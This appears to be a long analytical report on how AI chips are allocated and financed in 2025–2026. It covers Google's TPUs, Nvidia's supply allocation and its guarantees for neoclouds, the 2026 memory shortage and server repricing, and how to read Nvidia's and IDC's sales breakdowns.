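Few companies need enough chips to justify designing their own. If a chip costs $500 million to design, that adds $500 to the cost of each chip when the company makes a million of them, but $50,000 when it makes 10,000, which is more than the price of a B200. Epoch AI estimates that Google spent $12 billion to $13 billion on TPUs in 2025, and found that TPUs gave Google more AI compute than any other company at the end of that year. Meta and Microsoft also have custom chips, but far fewer.

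Google relies on Broadcom for its TPUs, while Amazon designs Trainium at Annapurna Labs, a chip company it bought in 2015. TSMC manufactures Trainium, and outside firms such as Marvell and Alchip have done part of the physical design for different generations.

For years both companies kept these chips in their own data centres and rented them out by the hour. One reason is that Google developed the TPU together with its own racks, network and software, so an outside owner would have needed Google's help to install and run it. Another is that a rented TPU brings in revenue for years and keeps the customer on Google's other services. Google also had few TPUs to spare. One analyst cited by Epoch AI claimed that a shortage had forced Google to buy Nvidia GPUs in large quantities.

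Google has since loosened its policy in two ways. Broadcom said in December 2025 that Anthropic had ordered $21 billion of complete TPU racks, which makes Anthropic the direct customer. Google has also begun placing TPUs in other companies' buildings. In August 2025 the data-centre owner TeraWulf announced that Google would guarantee up to $3.2 billion of lease payments by the neocloud Fluidstack, reportedly for a site in New York that would house TPUs.

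Direct sales of TPUs give large AI developers an alternative to Nvidia and more bargaining power. They help newcomers less. The first big outside buyer was already a frontier developer, and a buyer needs skilled engineers to move its software from Nvidia's platform to TPUs. TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs both need high-bandwidth memory and TSMC's advanced packaging, so while those are scarce, each extra TPU may mean one fewer GPU.

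### Who is served first

Nvidia does not publish a formula for dividing its chips when orders exceed supply. Huang told investors in February 2024 that it tried to allocate fairly and avoided sending chips to data centres that were not ready. Considering readiness is sensible because it avoids leaving GPUs idle, but it favours companies that secured land and power years earlier.

Nvidia has to reserve scarce components before it can divide its chips among customers. Akimitsu gives the market for high-bandwidth memory a concentration score of 4,174, equivalent to about 2.4 suppliers of equal size. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers of all kinds rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's November filing. Few other chip designers could commit a similar amount, so a large part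 of the world's scarce memory and packaging goes into products that Nvidia allocates.

Server makers then have their own queues. 第一财经 reported that Dell told analysts it checks whether a customer can get money, land and power before it accepts an AI order. Cheng said some Lenovo customers who used to ask for 30 days to pay now offer the full price in advance to secure their servers. Deloitte, the consultancy, puts lead times for the scarcest processors and memory at four to 13 months. It expects that buyers may have to plan 12 to 24 months ahead and lock in supply with advance payments and long-term agreements.

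A newcomer can struggle to secure chips because the server maker, lender and tenant each want assurances that depend on the others. The server maker wants proof of finance, the lender wants proof of a powered site and a paying tenant, and the tenant wants a firm delivery date. An established cloud company can show all of these at once or pay from its own cash. TrendForce warned in December 2025 that smaller data-centre companies and government projects could fall behind for lack of power or funding, but expected demand from the major cloud companies to stay strong.

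The first Vera Rubin deliveries offer some evidence about which buyers Nvidia prefers. By mid-November 2026, Nvidia was shipping the racks to Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius. Nvidia has bought shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, the two neoclouds in that group. Favouritism could explain why they received racks early, but so could fast installation. CoreWeave told investors that it had installed more than 50,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs within weeks of getting access to the buildings. Nvidia said in September 2025 that every customer would remain a priority, whether or not Nvidia had invested in it.

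Jonathan Ross, who then ran the rival chip company Groq, told *The Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that buyers feared slower deliveries if Nvidia learned they were talking to competitors. Ross had an obvious interest in making this claim, and no regulator had established it.

In its annual report for the year to January 2025, Nvidia disclosed that competition authorities in the European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom, China and South Korea had requested information about its GPU sales, how it allocated supply, and its investments in AI developers. Such requests are not accusations. China went further in September 2025, when its market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken competition law in connection with its purchase of the networking company Mellanox.

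Economists call it foreclosure when a company uses its control of an essential input to keep it from rivals further down the supply chain. Akimitsu applies that idea to AI and finds that regulators have mostly focused on AI models rather than on access to inputs. The US Federal Trade Commission only recently began to study how partnerships between cloud companies and model developers affect access to compute.

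### How neoclouds pay, and how Nvidia helps them

Most neoclouds can't buy at scale with their own money. A neocloud usually signs a contract of several years with a customer that lenders trust, borrows against the contract and the GPUs to buy the hardware, and repays the loan from the customer's payments. CoreWeave raised $2.3 billion in 2023 with H100s as collateral. A neocloud without a trusted customer pays more interest or gets no loan, so new chips tend to serve the needs of AI developers and technology companies that are already large.

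Nvidia has filled part of this gap itself. It buys shares in neoclouds and AI developers, some of which then buy its products. Its holdings of listed shares rose from $12.9 billion to $30.2 billion between January and April 2026, through both new purchases and higher share prices. It also promises to cover up to $3.5 billion in land, power and building costs if certain AI cloud companies default on their data-centre leases, according to a Jon Peddie Research report on remarks by Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress. Nvidia has also signed leases of about 15 years on data centres that it expects to hand over to other companies. That could help a neocloud that landlords would turn away, and it gives Nvidia a say in who gets the site.

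The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* described Nvidia as "something of a central bank" for firms that expand its market beyond the technology giants. In *Huang*, Dina (2026) summarized the report and noted that Nvidia was also in talks to support Firmus, a neocloud that had tried and failed to list on the stock market.

Nvidia's largest single guarantee supports a campus for OpenAI in Ohio. In July 2026, *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) described reports of a $250 billion guarantee and another $350 billion in chip financing. In August, Nvidia signed a deal that capped the guarantee at $105 billion and covered the value of the buildings rather than OpenAI's rent, according to *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026).

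Nvidia can make a data centre cheaper to finance by guaranteeing the building's value. For example, a lender might finance a data centre for $100 million but fear that it would sell for only $60 million if the tenant left. If Nvidia promises to cover the shortfall, up to a limit, the lender risks much less and can charge a lower rate, although Nvidia has paid nothing yet. In return for Nvidia's guarantee, the Ohio campus will host only Nvidia equipment, with limited exceptions, under 20-year leases to OpenAI.

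As of 25 October 2026, Nvidia's guarantees could require it to pay up to $118 billion in total, but it had paid nothing on them, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). The Ohio campus accounts for up to 89% of that maximum, so by dollar value the guarantees mostly help a developer that was already at the frontier.

#### The charge of circular finance

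Critics argue that Nvidia creates part of its own demand. If it invests in a neocloud that spends the money on GPUs, the cash comes back as revenue and the sale looks like independent demand. The investor Tunguz (2026) made this case after Nvidia's August results. Sales to hyperscalers had grown by 13% in a quarter and sales to everyone else by 25%, while customers were taking an average of 60 days to pay, up from 45. Tunguz counted $581 billion of commitments that supported this growth, including $101 billion of shares in AI start-ups and neoclouds that buy Nvidia's chips.

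The $581 billion total overstates Nvidia's help to its customers. Nvidia's commitments to its own suppliers stood at $279 billion at the time, so nearly half of the total appears to be money Nvidia will spend on memory, packaging and other inputs. Slower payment can also have ordinary causes, such as very large shipments near the end of a quarter. The $101 billion in shares is harder to dismiss, because it exceeds Nvidia's total revenue of $96.2 billion that quarter.

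Nvidia answered an earlier version of the charge in a November 2025 memo to analysts, writing that it did not rely on vendor financing to increase its revenue and that its investments were small compared with its sales. The second point has weakened as the investments have grown. A year later Kress, then also interim chief executive, defended the guarantees on the narrower ground that they take effect only once a project's financing, land, power and chip purchases are under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). In October, Huang described neocloud demand as "off the charts".

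People rent the GPUs that neoclouds buy, so the demand for computing is real. But a purchase that depended on Nvidia's money or contractual commitments is weak evidence of what the buyer could have afforded alone, and such buyers would be the first to stop ordering if Nvidia withdrew that support.

### The 2026 shortage and repriced orders

Memory became the most disruptive shortage of 2026. Contract prices for server memory rose 64% in the second half of 2025, with a further rise of about 270% expected over 2026, according to TrendForce figures cited by 第一财经. HPE told investors in November that supplies of memory and flash storage could stay tight until the second half of 2028.

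The effect on a server's cost depends on how much of that cost is memory:

$$\text{increase in server cost} = \text{memory's share of cost} \times \text{increase in memory price}$$

Memory and storage make up more than half of the parts cost of an ordinary server, according to The Stack's *HPE boss*. If their price rises by 60% between quote and delivery, the server's parts cost rises by at least 30%. Akimitsu argues that the main risk to buyers from a scarce input is usually losing supply, not paying more, because the input is a small part of the final cost. Memory was an exception in 2026 because it was both scarce and a large part of the cost.

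Server makers responded by asking some customers to pay more for orders they had already placed. 第一财经 reports increases of 25% to 45% on some orders with Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro, none of which had commented publicly. The *Financial Times* first reported that suppliers had told buyers with fixed-price orders to pay more once the equipment was ready or risk losing it, as summarised in *Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro Are Hiking AI Server Prices* (Faisal, 2026). One person familiar with the market said that GPU servers had gone up by at least 20% to 30%, and that servers with ordinary processors had at least tripled in price.

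The best-documented case involves a smaller increase. XTX Markets, a British trading firm, agreed to buy 1,680 GPU servers from Dell for about $549 million for a data centre in Finland. It paid another $5 million to fix the price. Dell later asked for $62 million to $70 million more, or 11% to 13% of the contract. XTX sued in Ireland and placed $70 million in escrow until the dispute is settled, so that deliveries could continue. Dell said it was unwilling to lose tens of millions of dollars, according to The Irish Times' *Dell sued by Finnish company over $70m price increase* (2026). The court scheduled the case for December.

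The XTX contract was unusual because the buyer had paid for certainty. Dell's standard terms of November 2026 let it cancel an accepted order or raise its price at any time before shipping. Lenovo's terms allow price increases even after it has charged the customer. At both companies, a separate written agreement overrides the standard terms, which favours large customers with the lawyers and leverage to negotiate one.

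In February, HPE cut the validity of some server quotes from 30 days to 14 and reserved the right to reprice orders before shipment. It restored the 30 days for dealers in June, and in August it promised fixed prices on confirmed orders below $1 million. A firm that buys a few servers is therefore fairly safe from repricing, but HPE could still reprice an order for ten racks unless the contract says otherwise.

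Hyperscalers can absorb higher prices most easily because they have cash, long-term contracts and, in some cases, their own memory supply. But Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly warns biggest customers of 15% price hikes on AI servers* described increases for Nvidia's largest buyers too. Ferreira (2026), in *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%*, reported that trading firms have also kept buying because they consider the compute worth the higher prices.

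Neoclouds are in a weaker position because many have promised tenants a fixed rent for several years and can't pass on any increase in hardware costs. Server makers are under pressure too. Supermicro's operations used $434 million of cash in its latest quarter, while Dell's brought in almost $4.5 billion, so Dell is better able to stock up on memory before prices rise again.

### The same order for a hyperscaler and a neocloud

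Suppose a hyperscaler and a neocloud each want 10,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs in complete racks. Epoch AI puts the typical price, with networking, at just under $50,000 per GPU, so the neocloud pays about $500 million. With a 5% to 10% discount, the hyperscaler pays $450 million to $475 million.

Each company borrows the full amount and repays it in five equal yearly instalments. For a loan $P$ at a yearly interest rate $r$, the instalment is

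$$A = \frac{P\,r}{1-(1+r)^{-5}}$$

The example assumes the hyperscaler borrows at 5% and the neocloud at 9%. Real rates vary with the borrower and the date. In 2025, Meta sold five-year bonds at about 4.2%, and CoreWeave sold bonds of similar length at 9.25%.

| | Hyperscaler | Neocloud |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | $450–475 million | $500 million |
| Interest rate | 5% | 9% |
| Yearly payment | $104–110 million | $129 million |
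| Total over five years | $520–549 million | $643 million |

The neocloud pays 17% to 24% more for the same machines, mostly because it pays more interest. If both companies paid $500 million for the machines, the neocloud's higher interest rate would still cost it an extra $65 million over five years. The hyperscaler's discount is worth $29 million to $58 million, including the interest it saves. A guarantee that lowers a neocloud's borrowing costs can therefore be worth more than a discount on the chips.

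In a check on CoreWeave's revenue, Epoch AI assumed that Blackwell GPUs rent for $3 an hour and that customers use them 80% of the time. At those rates, 10,000 GPUs bring in $210 million a year. After its loan payment, the neocloud has $82 million left for power, buildings, staff and profit. If the server maker raises the price by 25%, the neocloud has $50 million left, and if it raises the price by 45%, $24 million. The hyperscaler would still have $84 million to $91 million after a 15% increase, more than the neocloud has without any increase.

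Even so, the neocloud may do better to pay the higher price than to switch suppliers. It loses $17.5 million in rental income for each month without the GPUs, so a 25% price increase, or $125 million, equals about seven months of lost income before running costs. Starting again with another supplier could easily take that long, because the scarcest parts have lead times of four to 13 months.

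## Reading the chipmaker's sales figures

The neocloud's $500 million order first becomes public as a small part of Nvidia's quarterly revenue. Nvidia breaks that revenue down in two ways that help show who is getting its chips. It reports how much its largest direct customers bought, and since May 2026 it has divided data-centre sales between the biggest cloud and internet companies and everyone else. Neither breakdown directly identifies the owners or users of the chips.

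Nvidia's fiscal year ends on the last Sunday in January. Fiscal 2026 ended on 25 January 2026, and the third quarter of fiscal 2027 ended on 25 October 2026. Most quarters last 13 weeks, but the fourth quarter of fiscal 2027 will last 14. Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion for that quarter, according to secwatch.observer. That is 12% more than the third quarter's $115.8 billion, but revenue per week would rise by only 4%.

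### Who pays Nvidia

Direct customers buy from Nvidia, and indirect customers buy Nvidia's products through direct customers. Nvidia lists cloud providers and AI developers under both. Microsoft, for example, is a direct customer when it buys the chips itself and an indirect one when Foxconn buys them and sells Microsoft the finished rack. Nvidia reports the share of revenue from each direct customer that reaches 10%, the threshold in US accounting rules, but doesn't name these customers. Its segment notes give no percentages for indirect customers.

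In fiscal 2026, Nvidia made 22% of its revenue from one direct customer and 14% from another. Together they paid about $78 billion of the $215.9 billion total. Either could be an assembler that buys chips for other companies, so these figures don't establish that two companies ended up with more than a third of Nvidia's output. If Foxconn bought $30 billion of chips and built racks for Microsoft, Oracle and a neocloud, Nvidia would report one customer at 14%, although the chips would have three eventual owners. Conversely, a cloud company could take 18% of the output through three contract makers, each with 6% of Nvidia's revenue, and none of them would reach the 10% threshold for disclosure.

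Nvidia's geographic figures confirm that assemblers are an important sales channel. The company reports revenue by the location of its customers' headquarters, and customers based in Taiwan accounted for $42.3 billion in fiscal 2026. Nvidia estimated that 76% of its data-centre revenue from these customers related to end customers in the United States and Europe.

The same figures imply that the largest direct customer had its headquarters in the United States. Its 22% share comes to $47.5 billion, more than Nvidia sold to all Taiwanese customers combined, and sales to China and the rest of the world were smaller still. This rules out Foxconn and Quanta, unless Nvidia classed one of them by an American subsidiary's address. The customer could be a cloud company or an American server brand, so it may or may not have run the chips itself. The second customer, at $30.2 billion, could be either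 American or Taiwanese.

Nvidia's latest quarterly report on file, from August 2026, shows how quickly its mix of large direct customers can change. In the quarter to July, one direct customer was above the 10% threshold, at 16% of revenue, or $15.4 billion. Over the first half of the fiscal year, three were above it, at 16%, 15% and 13%. At least two of those three must have dropped below 10% in the second quarter after buying much more in the first.

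Subtracting the second quarter from the half-year totals gives a clue to what happened:

| Headquarters of direct customer | Quarter to April 2026 | Quarter to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $63.8 billion | $60.1 billion |
| Taiwan | $12.0 billion | $27.0 billion |
| China, including Hong Kong | $4.6 billion | $7.9 billion |
| Other | $1.3 billion | $1.3 billion |

Sales to American direct customers fell while sales to Taiwanese ones more than doubled. The two customers that dropped below 10% were American, since each had bought more in the first quarter than all Taiwanese customers together. Some American companies may have started buying chips through Taiwanese contract manufacturers instead of directly. Nvidia doesn't explain the change, and a real shift in demand could also have contributed. But its sales to the largest cloud and internet companies rose 13% in the same quarter,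 so those companies had not stopped buying.

A year earlier, two direct customers had accounted for 39% of a quarter's revenue. The fall to a single customer at 16% could reflect broader demand or only a change in who takes delivery. The direct-customer figures are useful for judging how much Nvidia depends on particular buyers, but of little use for estimating how many organisations end up with large clusters.

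The next set of percentages is late. Nvidia usually files its full quarterly report, the 10-Q, on the day it announces results, but in November it published a supplementary document and promised the report later, according to *Nvidia breaks its cycle…* (footnoted\*, 2026). *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company then missed the filing deadline after finding weaknesses in its financial controls. US regulators were reportedly investigating its disclosures at the time. Weak controls make errors more likely but don't show that any particular sales figure is wrong.

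### Hyperscale and ACIE

The newer breakdown comes closer to identifying the operator. In May 2026, Nvidia (2026) divided its data-centre business into Hyperscale and ACIE (AI Clouds, Industrial and Enterprise). At that time, Nvidia defined Hyperscale as public clouds and the world's largest consumer internet companies, and ACIE as purpose-built AI data centres across industries and countries.

Huang told investors that the business had grown so large that dividing it would make it easier to understand. Gizmodo interpreted the change as an attempt to prove that Nvidia's revenue was diversified, and called ACIE a "catch-all category". Both explanations are reasonable, because the split adds information missing from the direct-customer figures, and Nvidia benefits when investors see it as less dependent on a few technology giants.

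Neither definition mentions server makers. Nvidia presumably classifies a sale to Dell by who buys the server from Dell, but it hasn't published its method or a list of the companies in each category. Based on the definitions, Nvidia probably treats common cases as follows.

| Purchase | Likely category |
|---|---|
| Amazon buys chips and rents them to Anthropic | Hyperscale |
| Oracle buys chips and rents them to OpenAI | Hyperscale, because Oracle runs a public cloud |
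| CoreWeave buys chips and rents them to Microsoft | ACIE, because CoreWeave is an AI cloud |
| An AI developer buys chips for its own data centre | ACIE |
| A bank or public laboratory buys ten racks | ACIE |

An AI developer's demand can thus appear in either category, depending on which company it rents compute from. If Microsoft rented more capacity from CoreWeave and built less itself, Hyperscale's share of Nvidia's sales would fall even though Microsoft had as much compute as before. Hyperscale may also include Chinese internet companies, so it is not the same as the combined purchases of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle.

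Nvidia's management presents ACIE as evidence of a broad market. On the August results call, Kress attributed its growth to "AI natives, enterprises, and sovereign customers" (quoted in Tunguz). AI natives are companies built around AI from the start. Estrada (2026) reported in *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from* that Kress also told investors customers outside the hyperscalers would represent roughly half of the data-centre business. ACIE's share that quarter was 45%.

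Kress supported the point by saying that venture investors put more than $400 billion into AI companies in the first half of 2026 and that about 70% of such funding goes on compute. That would be $280 billion, almost four times the $72.5 billion of ACIE revenue Nvidia reported for its first two fiscal quarters, so most of the money can't have gone into ACIE hardware in the same period. Much of it will be spent on renting compute over several years, often from hyperscalers, so AI start-ups can grow while ownership of the hardware stays concentrated.

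### One quarter with two different splits

In May, Nvidia reported that Hyperscale had accounted for $33.8 billion, or 54%, of its $62.3 billion data-centre revenue in the fourth quarter of fiscal 2026. Three months later, it raised the Hyperscale figure for the same quarter to $42.2 billion, or 68%, and left total data-centre revenue unchanged.

A footnote to the August table explains that Nvidia moved one company from ACIE to Hyperscale because that company's business model had changed, and recalculated earlier quarters to match. The segment note of the August 10-Q gives the same explanation. Neither document names the company, but subtracting the May figures from the August ones shows how much it bought. In the next table, amounts are in billions of dollars and percentages are Hyperscale's share of data-centre revenue.

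| Quarter ending | Data-centre revenue | Hyperscale, May version | Hyperscale, revised | Moved company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 22.6 | 10.7 (47%) | 10.9 (48%) | 0.2 |
| July 2024 | 26.3 | 10.6 (40%) | 13.4 (51%) | 2.8 |
| October 2024 | 30.8 | 13.4 (44%) | 15.6 (51%) | 2.2 |
| January 2025 | 35.6 | 19.1 (54%) | 19.9 (56%) | 0.9 |
| April 2025 | 39.1 | 17.6 (45%) | 22.3 (57%) | 4.7 |
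| July 2025 | 41.1 | 23.9 (58%) | 24.2 (59%) | 0.3 |
| October 2025 | 51.2 | 30.3 (59%) | 35.1 (69%) | 4.8 |
| January 2026 | 62.3 | 33.8 (54%) | 42.2 (68%) | 8.4 |
| April 2026 | 75.2 | 37.9 (50%) | 43.1 (57%) | 5.2 |
| July 2026 | 89.0 | – | 48.7 (55%) | – |
| October 2026 | 107.6 | – | 60.1 (56%) | – |

The October 2026 split comes from secwatch.observer's automated summary of Nvidia's results and is consistent with the revised series. The summary gives ACIE revenue of $47.5 billion, up 195% from a year earlier, which matches growth from the revised October 2025 figure of $16.1 billion. Growth from the May version's figure of $20.9 billion would have been 128%.

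In the quarter to January 2026, the reclassified company alone accounted for $8.4 billion, or 29%, of the revenue Nvidia had originally classed as ACIE. Networking made up 16% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue that fiscal year. If it made up the same share of the company's spending, and the company paid $30,000 to $40,000 per accelerator, the company bought roughly 175,000 to 235,000 accelerators in three months, which is enough for a frontier developer. Reading the May table as evidence of many mid-sized buyers would therefore have been wrong for nearly a third of the category.

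SpaceX, which has absorbed xAI and now operates it as SpaceXAI, is the most likely candidate. Gene Munster of the investment firm Deepwater Asset Management inferred that SpaceX was the company Nvidia had moved, according to Channelchek's *Nvidia’s Quiet Growth Engine Is Now Orbiting the Earth*. SpaceXAI had bought chips to train its own models, but it was becoming a cloud provider as well. IDC (2026) described an agreement under which it sells capacity at Colossus, its Memphis computing centre, to Anthropic.

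The purchases also partly fit SpaceX's history. They jumped from $0.2 billion to $2.8 billion in the quarter to July 2024, when xAI was building its first Memphis cluster. They fit less well with Munster's own estimate, reported by Benzinga (2026), that SpaceX made up about 5% of Nvidia's revenue in the July 2026 quarter and 3% in the quarter before. Three per cent of that earlier quarter's revenue is $2.4 billion, less than half of the $5.2 billion the tables imply. Munster's estimate may be too low, but Nvidia hasn't confirmed that the buyer is SpaceX.

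If the company is SpaceX, the case also shows how a very large buyer can be missing from the direct-customer figures. The company bought $18.1 billion of Nvidia hardware in fiscal 2026, about 8% of Nvidia's total revenue. Dell and Supermicro assembled xAI's first racks, so Nvidia would have recorded at least some of xAI's purchases under their names.

The reclassification follows Nvidia's definitions, since SpaceXAI now sells compute to others. But CoreWeave also rents accelerators to AI developers, and Nvidia puts AI clouds in ACIE. The boundary depends partly on Nvidia's judgement, and a single decision moved the Hyperscale share by 13 percentage points in one quarter. Analysts who use these shares to estimate who owns Nvidia's chips need to check whether their figures use the old or new classification.

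### What the falling share shows

In the revised series, Hyperscale's share rose from 48% in early fiscal 2025 to 69% in October 2025, then dropped to 55% by July 2026. Tunguz described a fall from 59% to 55% between July 2025 and July 2026. Those figures are correct, but the year-over-year comparison leaves out the ten-point rise to October 2025 and the 14-point fall that followed.

Even with the reclassified company excluded from both the Hyperscale figure and the total, Hyperscale's share fell from 63% to 54% between the January and April quarters of 2026. Hyperscale revenue still rose by 15% between the January and July quarters, but ACIE revenue doubled from $20.1 billion to $40.3 billion as companies outside the largest clouds and consumer internet firms took delivery of far more Nvidia hardware.

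In the year before that surge, from October 2024 to October 2025, ACIE revenue grew by only 6% while Hyperscale revenue more than doubled. Part of the 195% growth reported in November 2026 is therefore a recovery from a low base. Over the two years to October 2026, ACIE revenue grew 3.1-fold and Hyperscale revenue 3.8-fold. ACIE's share of the data-centre business fell from 52% in early 2024 to 44% in the latest quarter, leaving Nvidia's sales more concentrated in Hyperscale.

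The trend also paused in the latest quarter. Hyperscale revenue grew by 23% from July to October and ACIE revenue by 18%, which lifted Hyperscale's share to 56%. One quarter is not enough to establish a new direction, especially since a few large deliveries can shift billions of dollars in revenue from one quarter to the next.

A category total doesn't show how many buyers it includes. ACIE's $47.5 billion could represent ten companies with roughly a thousand racks each, or a thousand companies with about ten each. Purchases by the company that was moved suggest that a few very large buyers can greatly affect a category's total.

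Some of ACIE's growth also depends on Nvidia as a customer. Under what Nvidia calls AI cloud agreements, a neocloud buys Nvidia's hardware and Nvidia commits to rent capacity from it. The neocloud may instead sell that capacity to others at a better price, and Nvidia's commitment shrinks as outside customers use the capacity or Nvidia uses it for its own research. In July 2026, these commitments totalled $36 billion over several years. Nvidia says the agreements are meant to give start-ups, research organisations and governments more access to compute. If those customers don't appear, hardware that Nvidia sold and reported as ACIE revenue will supply compute to Nvidia itself.

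Custom chips create another problem, because they are missing from both categories. Suppose hyperscalers spend $50 billion with Nvidia in a quarter and everyone else spends $40 billion, which gives the hyperscalers a 56% share. If they also spend $20 billion on custom chips for their own data centres, their share of the combined spending is 64%. When Google replaces an order for Nvidia GPUs with TPUs, Nvidia's figures show a less concentrated market, although Google has lost no capacity.

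Revenue is also a poor measure of computing power when generations overlap. Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in the October quarter, almost a fifth of data-centre sales (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). A Rubin GPU performs more than three times as many 8-bit operations per second as a Blackwell GPU, while Chu and colleagues put its capital cost only 45% higher. A dollar spent on Vera Rubin therefore buys more than twice as much peak arithmetic as one spent on Blackwell. Early deliveries went to both Hyperscale and ACIE customers, but Nvidia hasn't published how the $20 billion divides between them, so ACIE's share of the computing power could be larger or smaller than its 44% share of revenue.

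### AMD and Broadcom

AMD discloses less about its buyers. In its accounts for 2025, the data-centre segment combined Instinct accelerators with EPYC processors, which also go into ordinary servers. Strong EPYC sales can therefore raise the segment's revenue even if AMD ships no more accelerators. AMD sometimes comments on accelerator revenue or announces a large customer, but it has not regularly published a breakdown comparable to Hyperscale and ACIE.

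Broadcom divides its accounts into semiconductors and software, and its management gives a separate figure for AI semiconductors when it announces results. That figure includes networking chips, which can end up in clusters built around other companies' accelerators. Broadcom's custom chips are easier to trace than Nvidia's GPUs because each design has very few possible buyers. It sells TPUs to Google or to one of the few companies Google has agreed to share the design with, such as Anthropic. But Anthropic's $21 billion order was for complete racks, while Google buys finished chips, so a dollar of Broadcom's revenue from Anthropic may represent less computing power than a dollar from Google.

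## Reading the server makers' sales figures

Server makers are one step closer to the operator than Nvidia or Broadcom, so their accounts can help test whether smaller brands are gaining market share. However, server makers seldom name their buyers. The broadest figures come from IDC, which estimates revenue for the whole server industry every quarter.

### What IDC counts

IDC measures vendor revenue, the money server makers earn from the machines they sell. It reached a record $166.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up 52% from a year earlier (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026, *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion in the Second Quarter*). IDC counts almost any computer that several users share over a network as a server. Servers with GPUs brought in $87.4 billion, and servers with other accelerators, including custom chips, brought in $27.5 billion. The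 remaining $51 billion or so, 31% of the market, came from servers that IDC counts as having no accelerator, so a brand's share of IDC's total is not the same as its share of AI servers.

IDC's release doesn't define ODM Direct. As the term is usually used, a server that Quanta builds for Google counts as ODM Direct, and the same server built for Dell counts under Dell, so each server should appear only once in the figures.

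ODM Direct sales, which analysts often use to track hyperscaler demand, are only a rough measure of it because neoclouds can also buy from contract makers and hyperscalers can buy from Dell. The dollar value may also depend on who paid for the chips. When a cloud company supplies its own accelerators, the contract maker's bill leaves out the most expensive parts of the server. IDC doesn't explain how it values such servers.

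### Two comparisons that point in opposite directions

The table combines IDC's second-quarter figures with those in *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Surpasses $122 Billion in the First Quarter* (Seminara and Fernandez, 2026). Percentages are shares of server revenue.

| | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODM Direct | 64.1% | 60.6% | 50.2% | 53.9% |
| Dell | 6.3% | 7.7% | 16.5% | 13.4% |
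| Supermicro | 4.3% | 4.7% | 7.6% | 6.1% |
| Lenovo | 4.4% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 5.1% |
| HPE | 3.4% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| IEIT Systems | 4.6% | 4.0% | 3.3% | 2.4% |
| Rest of Market | 13.0% | 15.5% | 14.8% | 15.6% |
| Total revenue | $94.1 billion | $109.4 billion | $122.6 billion | $166.3 billion |

The brands' two successive gains against ODM Direct are both year-over-year. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, however, ODM Direct's share rose by 3.7 percentage points and Dell's fell by 3.1. ODM Direct revenue grew by $28.1 billion between those quarters, almost two-thirds of the whole market's growth, while Dell's grew by $2 billion.

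Shipment figures from DIGITIMES also suggest that sales are shifting back towards the largest cloud companies. Hsiao (2026), in *Global server market, 2Q 2026*, found that large US cloud companies bought 11.6% more servers in the second quarter than in the first, while branded makers shipped 5.6% fewer, partly because ordinary firms were less willing to accept higher prices.

The swing may not last. Hsiao expected Dell, Supermicro and HPE to ship 5.8% more servers in the third quarter, and purchases by the large US clouds to grow only 1.7%. A few deliveries to hyperscalers can move ODM Direct's share by several points, so the safest reading is that brands are well above their early 2025 level but their share stopped rising in the spring of 2026.

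### Smaller brands kept pace

Dell gained the most share over the year to the second quarter of 2026. Its rise of 5.7 percentage points equalled about 85% of what ODM Direct lost. Supermicro and Lenovo also gained share, while HPE lost a little.

Rest of Market, which covers every brand too small for IDC's top five, increased its market share from 15.5% to 15.6%. Its revenue grew by 53% from a year before, almost exactly as fast as the market, but these companies didn't take business from the hyperscalers' contract makers or the leading brands. Tier 2 OEMs, the brands outside the four leaders, also include IEIT Systems, a Chinese company whose sales fell. Their combined share dropped from 19.5% to 18%, while the four leaders' share rose from 19.9% to 28.1%. In the first-quarter comparison, the smaller brands' share rose from 17.6% to 18%, a far smaller gain than Dell's.

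IDC doesn't list the companies in Rest of Market. There must be at least seven, because together they sold $26 billion and none can have sold more than IEIT's $4 billion. They probably include ASUS and Gigabyte from Taiwan, Cisco from the United States, Fujitsu from Japan, and Huawei, H3C and xFusion from China. Some of the Chinese companies sell machines with Chinese accelerators, so the category could grow without more Nvidia chips reaching small brands. The category could also include sales to a very large buyer. At $4 million a rack, a $3 billion contract with one AI developer would cover 54,000 GPUs, and the brand that won it could still be outside the top five.

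Stolarski, who leads IDC's server research, thinks the quarter's notable development was a change in who is buying, and points to neoclouds, government-backed projects and ordinary firms. That is plausible, but IDC's published table breaks down revenue by seller, so it doesn't show who is buying. IDC's regional figures give mixed support. Server revenue tripled in Canada and nearly doubled in Central and Eastern Europe, where it reached only $0.7 billion. US revenue grew by 55%, slightly faster than revenue worldwide, so the US share rose from about 66% to 67%.

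### The brands' autumn results

The four leading brands published newer figures in November 2026. Each discloses something different, so the amounts in this table shouldn't be ranked or added up.

| Company | Revenue in the latest quarter | Business still to come |
|---|---|---|
| Dell | $22.0 billion from AI servers | $132.3 billion AI backlog |
| Supermicro | $19.9 billion in total, 71% of it from AI products | Record backlog |
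| Lenovo | Just over $10 billion from its infrastructure division | $80 billion sales pipeline |
| HPE | $8.8 billion from servers of all kinds | $10.5 billion AI backlog |

The Supermicro, Lenovo and HPE figures come from 第一财经, except for Lenovo's revenue, which is calculated from the division's operating profit of just over $1 billion and its margin of 9.6%.

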